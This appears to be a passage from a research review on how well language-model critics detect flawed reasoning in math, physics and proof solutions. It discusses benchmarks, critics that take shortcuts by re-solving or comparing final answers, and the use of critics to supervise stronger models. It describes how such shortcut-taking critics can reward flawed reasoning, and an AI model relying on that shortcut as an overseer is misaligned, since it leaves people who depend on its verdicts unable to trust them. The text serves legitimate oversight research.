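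Such flaws are more common on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts check equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers in each part of ProcessBench. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, gives the balanced accuracy of an answer-comparer, a program that has the correct final answers and accepts every solution that matches.

| Part of ProcessBench | Right-answer solutions with a flaw | Flawed solutions with a right answer | Answer-comparer's balanced accuracy |
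|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 3% | 98% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 16% | 92% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 24% | 88% |
| OmniMath | 51.8% | 34% | 83% |

A critic that only compares final answers still scores 83% on the OmniMath part, where about half of the right answers come from flawed reasoning. Using hard problems isn't enough to prevent this shortcut, so a test designer has to deliberately select flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

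Reasoning models also reach right answers through unsound reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems with final answers. The models got 117 answers right, but the students found the reasoning sound in only 58 solutions. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 of the 31 answers were right, but none of those 13 had sound reasoning.

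*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap on IneqMath, which has 200 new test problems, many like the one above. On average, 29 models got 43.0% of the final answers right, but only 5.0% of their solutions both had the right answer and passed every check of the reasoning. The most common fault was a logical gap, found in 85.0% of solutions. In 59.7%, the model drew a general conclusion from a few cases, as the candidate above does.

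Guessing explains some of the right answers. About half of the problems only require choosing the relation between two expressions, such as ≥ or <, and always choosing the most common one would be right 26% of the time. The 5.0% may also be too low, because language models checked the solutions. A solution failed if any one of four judges objected, and the judge that checked arithmetic agreed with human labels only 71% of the time. The solvers date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.5's score of 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad suggests that newer models write much better proofs.

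Newer models still make these errors, but many are harmless. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. Eight of these errors were in ideas that the model later dropped or corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the answer.

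Only two of the errors undermined the argument for the answer. In one case, the model had to count an equation's eigenvalues below 14. It wrongly argued that every non-zero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice, so it counted zero and two equal non-zero values, three in total. The two non-zero values are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was correct.

### Experts disagree about what counts as a flaw

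Whether the solution to the inequality problem counts as flawed depends on the rules. It would probably pass under Yeadon and colleagues' rules, which count a step as wrong only if it asserts something false, because C is 2. It would fail under *Hard2Verify*, which treats a claim without enough support as an error. A marking prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also counts skipped steps as flaws.

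Researchers also differ on whether corrected mistakes and poor style count as errors. The prompt in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) allows mistakes that the solution itself corrects, while Yeadon and colleagues count any false claim as an error, even if the solution later corrects it. The multimodal test in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) counts spelling slips and inconsistent units as process errors. A critic that reads the solution carefully can therefore still lose marks for applying a different standard from the test's.

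Experts can disagree even under the same rules. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with those from a structured debate between two language models. The two sets matched for 95.6% of solutions on whether the final answer was right, but for only 79.3% on whether the solution contained an error. When both sets marked a step as wrong, it was the same step 51.4% of the time. The lead author, who couldn't see where each proposed label came from, had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 flaws in solutions with right answers.

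*AdvancedMathBench* deals with some of this by having experts read the whole proof and classify each error as either fatal to the argument or recoverable with a small correction or extra justification. Naming only the first error, as in ProcessBench, can give too much weight to a slip in notation and miss a later mistake that invalidates the proof.

### How well critics find right-answer flaws

Yeadon and colleagues tested eight critics, ranging from Qwen2.5-72B to Claude Fable 5, on their physics solutions. On solutions with right answers, the critics' average balanced accuracy was only 0.586, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Adding the correct answer to the prompt raised it to 0.597. The critics caught about 52% of the flaws in these solutions without the answer and 44% with it, but only 24 solutions had such flaws, so the drop could be due to chance.

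Seeing the correct answer helped critics much more on solutions with wrong answers, where the rejection rate rose by 30 percentage points. The researchers also showed critics the answer after their verdict and let them revise it. The critics then rejected 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously accepted, but only 18.0% of the flawed solutions with right answers they had accepted. The researchers had warned them in the prompt that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

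Checking each step separately may help. Guo and colleagues' ParaStepVerifier splits a solution into steps and has a language model judge each one in its own call, with the rest of the solution as context. The model checks for a list of errors, such as guessing, circular reasoning and misuse of inequalities. If any step fails, the program rejects the whole solution. With QwQ-32B as the judge, the F1 score for finding flawed solutions rose from 52.9 to 74.3. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose from 75.9 to 83.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same with an ordinary prompt, but cost almost ten times as much.

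The list of errors seems to have helped more than splitting the solution. Adding only the list to the ordinary prompt raised QwQ-32B's F1 to 66.7, while splitting without the list raised it to 57.6. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the list alone gave an F1 of 82.8, and splitting alone lowered the score.

These scores also cover wrong answers and proofs, so they don't isolate how well critics find flawed reasoning behind right answers. They also favour strict critics. About 60% of the solutions to problems with final answers were flawed, so a critic that rejected all of them would have an F1 of about 75. To show where ParaStepVerifier helps, Guo and colleagues would need to report separate results for sound solutions, flawed solutions with right answers, and solutions with wrong answers.

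### Proofs and other open-ended work

In *Hard2Verify*, 78.5% of the items are open-ended, so they have no final answer to compare. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 problems from recent olympiads. Experts then spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps in 200 of the responses. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked adequate support or relied on an earlier mistake.

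GPT-5 was the best critic. It judged whether whole responses were correct with a balanced accuracy of 89.7%, but its F1 for finding the first wrong step, calculated as in ProcessBench, was only 69.7. Some critics scored far lower than they had on ProcessBench. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5, and the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3. The missing final answers may explain part of these drops, but the problems were also harder, the solutions came from stronger models, and the marking was stricter.

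Weak critics failed mainly by marking nearly every step as correct. The researchers looked more closely at one fairly strong open model, Seed-OSS-36B, and found that it repeatedly accepted claims that lacked enough support. It accepted a step where Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved a general claim for only a single input, the same kind of flaw as in the inequality example. It also accepted a step where Claude Sonnet 4 had divided a proof into cases and left one out.

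VerifierBench, the part of *AdvancedMathBench* that tests critics, has 888 proofs for university-level problems. The table gives results for five of the eleven critics. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected. The stricter F1 score also requires the critic's explanation to agree with the experts'.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a good explanation | F1, verdict only | F1 with explanation |
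|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7% | 55.0 | 46.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest score with explanations, 65.1. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with an inadequate explanation. Even when there is no final answer to compare, as in proof problems, a critic can evidently reach the right verdict for bad reasons, perhaps by tending to reject proofs in general or by objecting to something harmless.

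GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of these cases it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a serious error. The scores probably understate how well critics do on ordinary proofs, because the researchers chose proofs on which Intern-S2-Preview-35B gave inconsistent verdicts. This choice may also help explain why that model had the lowest score.

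*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to medicine, science, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. On solutions to medical exam questions, the best model's verdicts had an F1 of 0.937, and it identified the expert's error in 80.4% of the flawed solutions. One clinician scored 0.548 and 34.4% on the same tasks.

Most of these tests still let a critic re-solve the problem and compare final answers, because Recchia and colleagues looked for errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong. The extended version of the paper, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), includes a prompt in which the critic must confirm whether the final answer is correct.

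One of the programming tests is an exception. The critic has to find what is wrong with an argument about whether a program works. The best model identified the expert's objection 76.8% of the time on a broad set of faulty arguments, but only 40.1% of the time on arguments that reached the right conclusion about the program for the wrong reasons. Human experts' success rate also fell, from 59.6% to 26.4%, so part of the difficulty may come from ambiguous labels.

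### Can a critic re-solve a proof?

A critic can write its own proof, but it can't judge a candidate by checking whether the two match, because two different proofs can both be valid, unlike two different answers to a problem with a single correct answer. A critic that compares only conclusions does no better than chance, because valid and invalid proofs usually both end with the statement given in the problem.

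Suppose the task is to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². A critic uses induction. It checks that the formula works for n = 1, then shows that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)². The candidate instead pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Each pair adds up to 2n, and the candidate claims there are n/2 pairs, for a total of n².

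The candidate's proof fails when n is odd, because the middle number has no partner. The critic can't find this gap from its own proof, which contains no pairs. It has to check the candidate's reasoning and ask whether the pairing always works. Experts might also disagree about how serious the gap is, since the middle number is n and one extra line repairs the proof.

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) show that correct proofs of the same problem can differ substantially in technique. They wanted to compare the quality of proofs but still chose 382 problems with final answers, partly because language models have known biases when judging whole proofs. Known answers made grading easier for a weaker judge, which checked the answer first and then whether the argument was complete.

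Writing its own proof can still help a critic. It may identify the hardest step and check that first, or find that a lemma in the candidate's proof is false. But it still has to follow the candidate's argument to use either finding. *The Open Proof Corpus* found that even official solutions raised judges' accuracy only slightly.

*AdvancedMathBench* compares 11 models as provers and as critics on the same 31 problems. Models that wrote better proofs rejected more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but they also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, with a correlation of −0.49. On answer-labelled items, by contrast, critics that re-solve the problem should accept more correct solutions the better they are at solving. With only 11 models, though, the negative correlation could be due to chance.

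A model that rarely makes a certain kind of mistake can still miss it when checking a proof. Only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step. As a critic, it accepted 25 invalid proofs with errors of this kind.

*Hard2Verify* reports a more hopeful result from having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own responses. On most problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because if 60% of a response's steps are correct, a critic that accepts every step also judges 60% of them correctly.

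### Controls for existing tests

On an existing test, researchers can show a critic the problem and the candidate's final answer without the steps. The critic can then only re-solve the problem, recall the answer or guess. If its score doesn't drop, the steps weren't making its verdicts more accurate. The critic might still use the steps when it has them and re-solve only when they are missing. Researchers could check for this by comparing its verdicts on each item. If it makes the same mistakes with and without the steps, it is probably using the same method both times.

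Yeadon and colleagues ran nearly the reverse experiment. They revealed the candidate's solution to critics one step at a time, so the critics couldn't see the final answer until the last step. Average balanced accuracy fell only from 0.637 to 0.614, but the share of first errors that critics located fell from 26.1% to 19.6%. Judging every step separately also gives a critic more chances to wrongly flag an error, so hiding the final answer may not have caused the drop.

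Giving every critic the correct answer removes the advantage of being a better solver. If critics differ mainly because some solve more of the problems, their scores should then move closer together. In Yeadon and colleagues' experiment, the scores did so on solutions with wrong answers. With the answer, Qwen3-32B rejected 96.2% of these solutions and Claude Fable 5 rejected 98.8%, although their overall balanced accuracies without it were 0.528 and 0.844. Across all the solutions, a wide gap remained between the best and worst critics, so they must also have differed in something besides knowing the answer.

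The researchers then gave seven critics false answers and described them as known to be correct. When the false answer matched a flawed solution's own wrong answer, critics rejected the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no answer. In 177 cases, a critic had located the exact first error without being given an answer. Given the matching false answer, it accepted the solution in 55% of those cases, compared with 1% when given the true answer.

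False answers also made critics reject sound solutions. When the supplied answer conflicted with a solution's correct answer, the rejection rate rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new rejections, the critic blamed a step in the middle of the solution, not the conclusion. A critic can therefore judge a solution by its final answer and still appear to have found an error in the reasoning. However, the critics had been told in the prompt that these answers were correct, so deferring to them was partly reasonable. Critics may trust an answer less when they have worked it out themselves.

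Another control is to set apart the problems a critic can't solve and score it separately on correct and incorrect candidate solutions to them. A pure re-solver would reject every correct solution in this group, while a critic that reads the steps should accept at least some. Feng and colleagues' published totals combine correct and incorrect candidates.

This control needs several solving attempts per problem, so that one unlucky attempt doesn't put a problem in the wrong group. It also needs problems that the critic fails to solve, and older datasets contain few of these for current models.

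The easiest control is to report, beside the critics' scores, the score of a program that just compares each final answer with the correct one. Yeadon and colleagues did this for physics solutions. The program's balanced accuracy was 0.888, although it caught none of the flaws in solutions with correct answers and couldn't locate any errors. Without the correct answer, the best critic, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.844. When the critics were given the answer, they averaged 0.796.

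A critic that scores above the answer-comparer baseline must be using something besides the final answer, though even a lower-scoring critic may be reading the steps. The baseline is 0.98 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, so critics there have almost no room to show through their verdicts that they use anything else. On a test made entirely of proofs, the baseline is 0.5, which leaves much more room.

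### Cost, labels and remaining shortcuts

Planting errors in solutions is easier than searching for flawed solutions that still reach the right answer. For the multimodal test, researchers chose fairly easy questions that several models answered correctly, then had a model insert one process error into a response without changing the final answer. As with other planted mistakes, a critic may find these errors by comparing intermediate values with those in its own solution, and the errors may differ from those models make naturally.

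Controls that use final answers depend on a correct answer key. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the supplied answer incorrect or physically unsound for 16 of them. A wrong key can make a critic accept a flawed solution, as the false answers did in their experiment.

| Design | Cost | Reliability of labels | What a critic can still exploit |
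|---|---|---|---|
| Natural right-answer flaws | Experts must read many solutions to find them | Experts often disagree about gaps and harmless slips | Comparing intermediate values |
| Planted right-answer flaws | Low, apart from checking that each insertion is a real error | Good for the planted error, but the original solution may contain others | Comparing intermediate values, or noticing text that looks altered |
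| Proofs | About two and a half hours per response for *Hard2Verify* | Depends on strict rules and repeated review | General suspicion, if a test scores only verdicts |
| Hiding the steps | One extra run per critic | Same as the existing test | The existing shortcut, which this control measures |
| Supplying the correct answer | One extra run per critic | Depends on the answer key | Comparing final answers, which becomes easier |
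| Scoring unsolved problems separately | Several solving attempts per problem | Depends on the answer key and how consistently the critic solves | Guessing, when few unsolved problems remain |
| Answer-comparer baseline | Almost nothing | Depends on the answer key | The existing shortcut, which this control measures |

When a test uses flawed solutions that reach the right answer, its designers can make it harder to exploit by including a sound solution to each problem, preferably one that takes an unusual route. A critic that rejects everything, or whatever differs from its own working, will then lose marks on the sound solutions. One of the critics Yeadon and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, caught 97% of all flawed solutions when it didn't have the correct answer, but accepted only 8% of the sound ones.

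## Is re-solving a legitimate way to check?

Re-solving is a sound way to check a final answer if the critic can solve the problem and doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the candidate's author. Test designers treat it as a shortcut because they want to measure how well a critic judges reasoning, but a user who only needs the right answer may not care how the critic got it. Re-solving works much less well for supervising models stronger than the critic or for showing a person where a solution went wrong.

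### A second derivation as a check

People who write difficult problems re-solve them to check their own work. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research, includes a stage in which a solver works from the problem statement alone. Reviewers then compare the attempt with the reference solution. A disagreement may mean the solver made a mistake, the wording is ambiguous or the reference is wrong, so the reviewers don't assume that either solution is right.

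A second derivation is useful only if it is independent of the first. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) argues that comparing a construction with another that shares its assumptions does not validate it. One of its results depended on a chain of five steps, each checked only against the step before. A twenty-line program then compared the chain's output with seven known values, and all seven matched.

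Developers of model critics have used re-solving on purpose since at least 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare two weaker models' responses to ten mathematics questions, judging each pair once in each order. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 judgements with the default prompt, in 6 when it reasoned step by step first, and in 3 when it first answered the question separately and then used its own answer as a reference. Ten questions are too few to show that using its own answer as a reference works better than reasoning step by step, but both methods did far better than the default prompt.

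GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it misjudged. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues give an elementary problem that it solved correctly on its own but got wrong after reading the two responses it was judging. Solving the problem first can protect a critic from being misled. Doing so would probably have helped Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted GPT-4o's mistake about the sum of two primes despite having solved the problem correctly elsewhere.

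*RM-R1* (2025) builds this approach into reward models, which score responses so that developers can train other models on the scores. Its models first classify the task. For a reasoning task, they solve the problem before judging the responses, while for ordinary conversation they write criteria for a good response. The paper reports that classifying tasks was indispensable to the results. This supports matching the method to the task, but it is weaker evidence that solving first helps.

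Some newer systems use re-solving alongside step-by-step checking. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, describe a system in which model agents bid for the right to work on the next stage of a task. For mathematics problems, it has three verifier prompts:

- The blind verifier sees only the problem and the claimed answer. It solves the problem from scratch and compares the answers.
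- The auditor sees the whole solution. Its prompt tells it to assume that there is an error and report the first wrong step.
- The general reviewer also sees the whole solution, recalculates the main steps and judges whether the logic is sound.

The system answered 74.8% of a set of OmniMath problems correctly, compared with 69.2% for a single attempt. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how much each verifier contributed.

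The auditor quotes the faulty step and explains what is wrong with it, while the blind verifier can only report that the two answers differ. In *ODSA*, a verifier that refutes an answer gives even less feedback, because it is told to reply with its own corrected answer and no explanation.

Re-solving may be enough if the user only wants a correct answer. Suppose a model answers 70% of problems correctly and a critic that re-solves them answers 95% correctly. As in the earlier examples, when both are wrong, they give the same answer 30% of the time. About 99.3% of the answers the critic accepts will then be correct, so reading the steps could raise that figure only slightly.

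### Supervising a stronger model

Many researchers hope that critics can supervise models more capable than themselves, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, filling in a Sudoku grid can be hard, but checking a completed one only requires making sure that no digit repeats in any row, column or box.

A critic that re-solves the problem loses this advantage because it has to do all the work of solving. Suppose a strong model answers 90% of problems correctly, but the critic can solve only 20% of them. With the same 30% chance of repeating a wrong answer, the critic accepts only 20% of the correct answers and 24% of the wrong ones. As a result, 88% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 90% of all the model's answers.

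Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether a model can check better than it can solve. They define three scores for the same task:

- G is the average quality of the answers the model writes.
- D is the quality of the answer it selects when it writes several and a discriminator, which predicts whether an answer has flaws, picks the best.
- C is the quality of the answer selected by looking for the one whose written critique reports the least serious flaw.

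If D is higher than G, the model can recognise better answers than it usually writes. If D is higher than C, it can detect flaws it doesn't put into words. But a gap between D and G doesn't prove that checking is easier than solving, because the gap could also arise if the discriminator re-solves the problem and favours the answer that matches its own.

On three simple tasks (addition, putting words in alphabetical order and answering questions about a passage), C was higher than D. Saunders and colleagues explain that people had checked whether each critique was valid, which gave C help that D didn't have. They therefore suggest a fairer version in which a model predicts how helpful each critique is. For someone supervising a model, though, this human help is a reason to want written critiques. A person who can't solve the problem can still confirm a specific criticism, but a rival answer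 is of little use to them.

Models can sometimes recognise correct solutions they would rarely find themselves, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with an AIME problem. A critic with this ability could help supervise a stronger solver, but re-solving the problem would waste that ability.

### Repeating the same mistakes

A critic can also be a good solver and still add little, if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures how much a critic adds with a quantity called verifier gain:

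verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − solver's accuracy

This estimates the improvement when a system keeps generating solutions until the critic accepts one. In the Sudoku-free example above, where the critic was much weaker than the solver, the result was a loss of about 2 percentage points.

The study covered 37 models and nine kinds of task. Critics added the least when they judged their own solutions and the most when they judged solutions from other model families. They also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Re-solving would produce this pattern, because similar models are more likely to reach the same wrong answer. But a critic that reads the steps may find familiar reasoning more convincing, so the pattern doesn't show which method the critics used.

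Reasoning models may gain little from checking their own solutions because they already check while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of DeepSeek models' solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These phrases don't prove that a model checked anything, but they fit the idea that a separate check has fewer mistakes left to find.

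Suppose a model checks its answer to a problem by solving the problem again, and accepts the answer if the two attempts match. On each attempt, it gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and one of many other wrong answers the rest of the time. Both attempts give the right answer 16% of the time and the common wrong answer 9% of the time, so about 64% of accepted answers are right.

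Now suppose the model gives the right answer only 20% of the time and the common wrong answer 60% of the time. The ratio becomes 4 to 36, so only about 10% of the accepted answers are right. Re-solving reinforces whichever answer the model gives most often, so it helps on problems the model usually gets right and does harm when one mistake is the most common answer.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that critics helped more on school mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on specialised knowledge. A critic that doesn't know a fact can't answer a question that depends on it or check someone else's answer. Matrix multiplication was also among the harder tasks to check. It has a well-known shortcut, which is to multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compare the results, although the paper attributes the difficulty to the lack of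 one. A critic that just multiplies the matrices again doesn't benefit from this shortcut.

### More solutions or more checking?

Solving a problem several more times may be a better use of computing power than checking one solution carefully. Majority voting re-solves the problem without a critic. The model solves it many times, and the system returns the most common answer.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with a critic trained to write a check of each solution. In the main experiment, versions of Llama-3.1-8B wrote and checked solutions to 128 MATH problems. The critic matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but it checked each one 32 times, and each check took about twice as much compute as writing a solution. One solution with all its checks therefore took about as much compute as 65 solutions without any.

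Singhi and colleagues counted this computing power and found that the critic needed eight times as much as the vote to match it. The critic beat the vote's best result by 3.8%, but only with 128 times as much. They found a similar pattern with larger models and with a reasoning model, QwQ-32B.

The critic's advantage was greatest on hard problems, where it improved on the vote by up to a relative 30%. The vote stopped improving after about 128 solutions, since extra attempts can't help when the most common answer is wrong. A critic that reads the solutions can still pick out a rare correct one. So re-solving takes less compute on most of these problems, but checking is more useful where the solver is weak.

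Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, compared checking an answer with giving the model more room on its first attempt. The checker was the same Qwen3-4B model that had written the answer. It had to run at least two checks before changing the answer, such as substituting it back into the problem or solving the problem by another route. A selective version checked only the answers that a second program predicted the checker could fix.

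| Test | Short attempt | Short attempt, always checked | Short attempt, selectively checked | Longer attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.0% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| GSM8K | 93.4% | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.5% |

The longer attempt did about as well as selective checking on both tests and used less text (28% less on MATH-500). Much of the benefit of checking seems to have come from finishing attempts that had run out of space. On GSM8K, checking raised accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6% on the 38 unfinished attempts, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the finished ones.

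Checking lowered accuracy most on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 76.5% to 72.3%. The checker changed 5.9% of all answers from right to wrong, so it can have corrected only about 1.8%. Dip and colleagues don't separate re-solving from the other kinds of check, but their results show that it is risky to let a second attempt automatically overrule the first.

### When there is no answer to recompute

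Some of the work that people most want critics to judge has no final answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. As with proofs, a critic can't judge a proposal by writing its own and checking whether the two match.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a critic has to choose the one that a confident researcher scored at least two points higher. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that experts would agree with the final labels 77% of the time.

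The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. The others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about ten percentage points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little.

The models' mistakes show some of what can go wrong when there is no answer to compare. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

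Fable 5 agreed with 69% of the labels on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its 60% agreement overall come from the same runs, it agreed with only about a quarter of the labels on the 18 pairs. Guessing would match about half of them, so it was probably applying the wrong standard fairly consistently.

The lack of a final answer may not be the only reason for the low scores. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The time estimate is right, since each researcher had 150 minutes for 15 proposals. Better labels and more thorough critics might give a different result.

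Models do much better at a related task in which they can measure their progress. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on a fixed research problem and learned from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts. This suggests that success on tasks with measurable results is a poor guide to how well a model can judge a proposal. It doesn't prove that feedback explains the difference, because designing experiments and judging proposals take different skills.

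### Where re-solving is enough

Re-solving works well for filtering answers to problems that the critic can reliably solve, and for finding mistakes in an answer key. The critic should preferably come from a different model family and finish its own solution before it sees the candidate's. If the answers differ, someone should look for the reason, as the *PHYRD* reviewers do, because the critic may be wrong.

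Re-solving is not enough when someone has to learn from the verdict or act on the reasoning, as a student or a programmer does. It is also a risky source of rewards in training, because it rewards flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. It is of little use for supervising a model that solves problems the critic can't, or for judging proofs and research proposals.

Developers can use both methods and look at where they disagree. In the baker's problem, a blind critic would accept the solution that reaches the right total with a wrong price. An auditor should object to the price, which gives a person a specific claim to check against the problem. If the blind critic rejects a solution that the auditor accepts, either the blind critic made a mistake or the auditor missed one, and a person should compare the blind critic's solution with the original before trusting either verdict.
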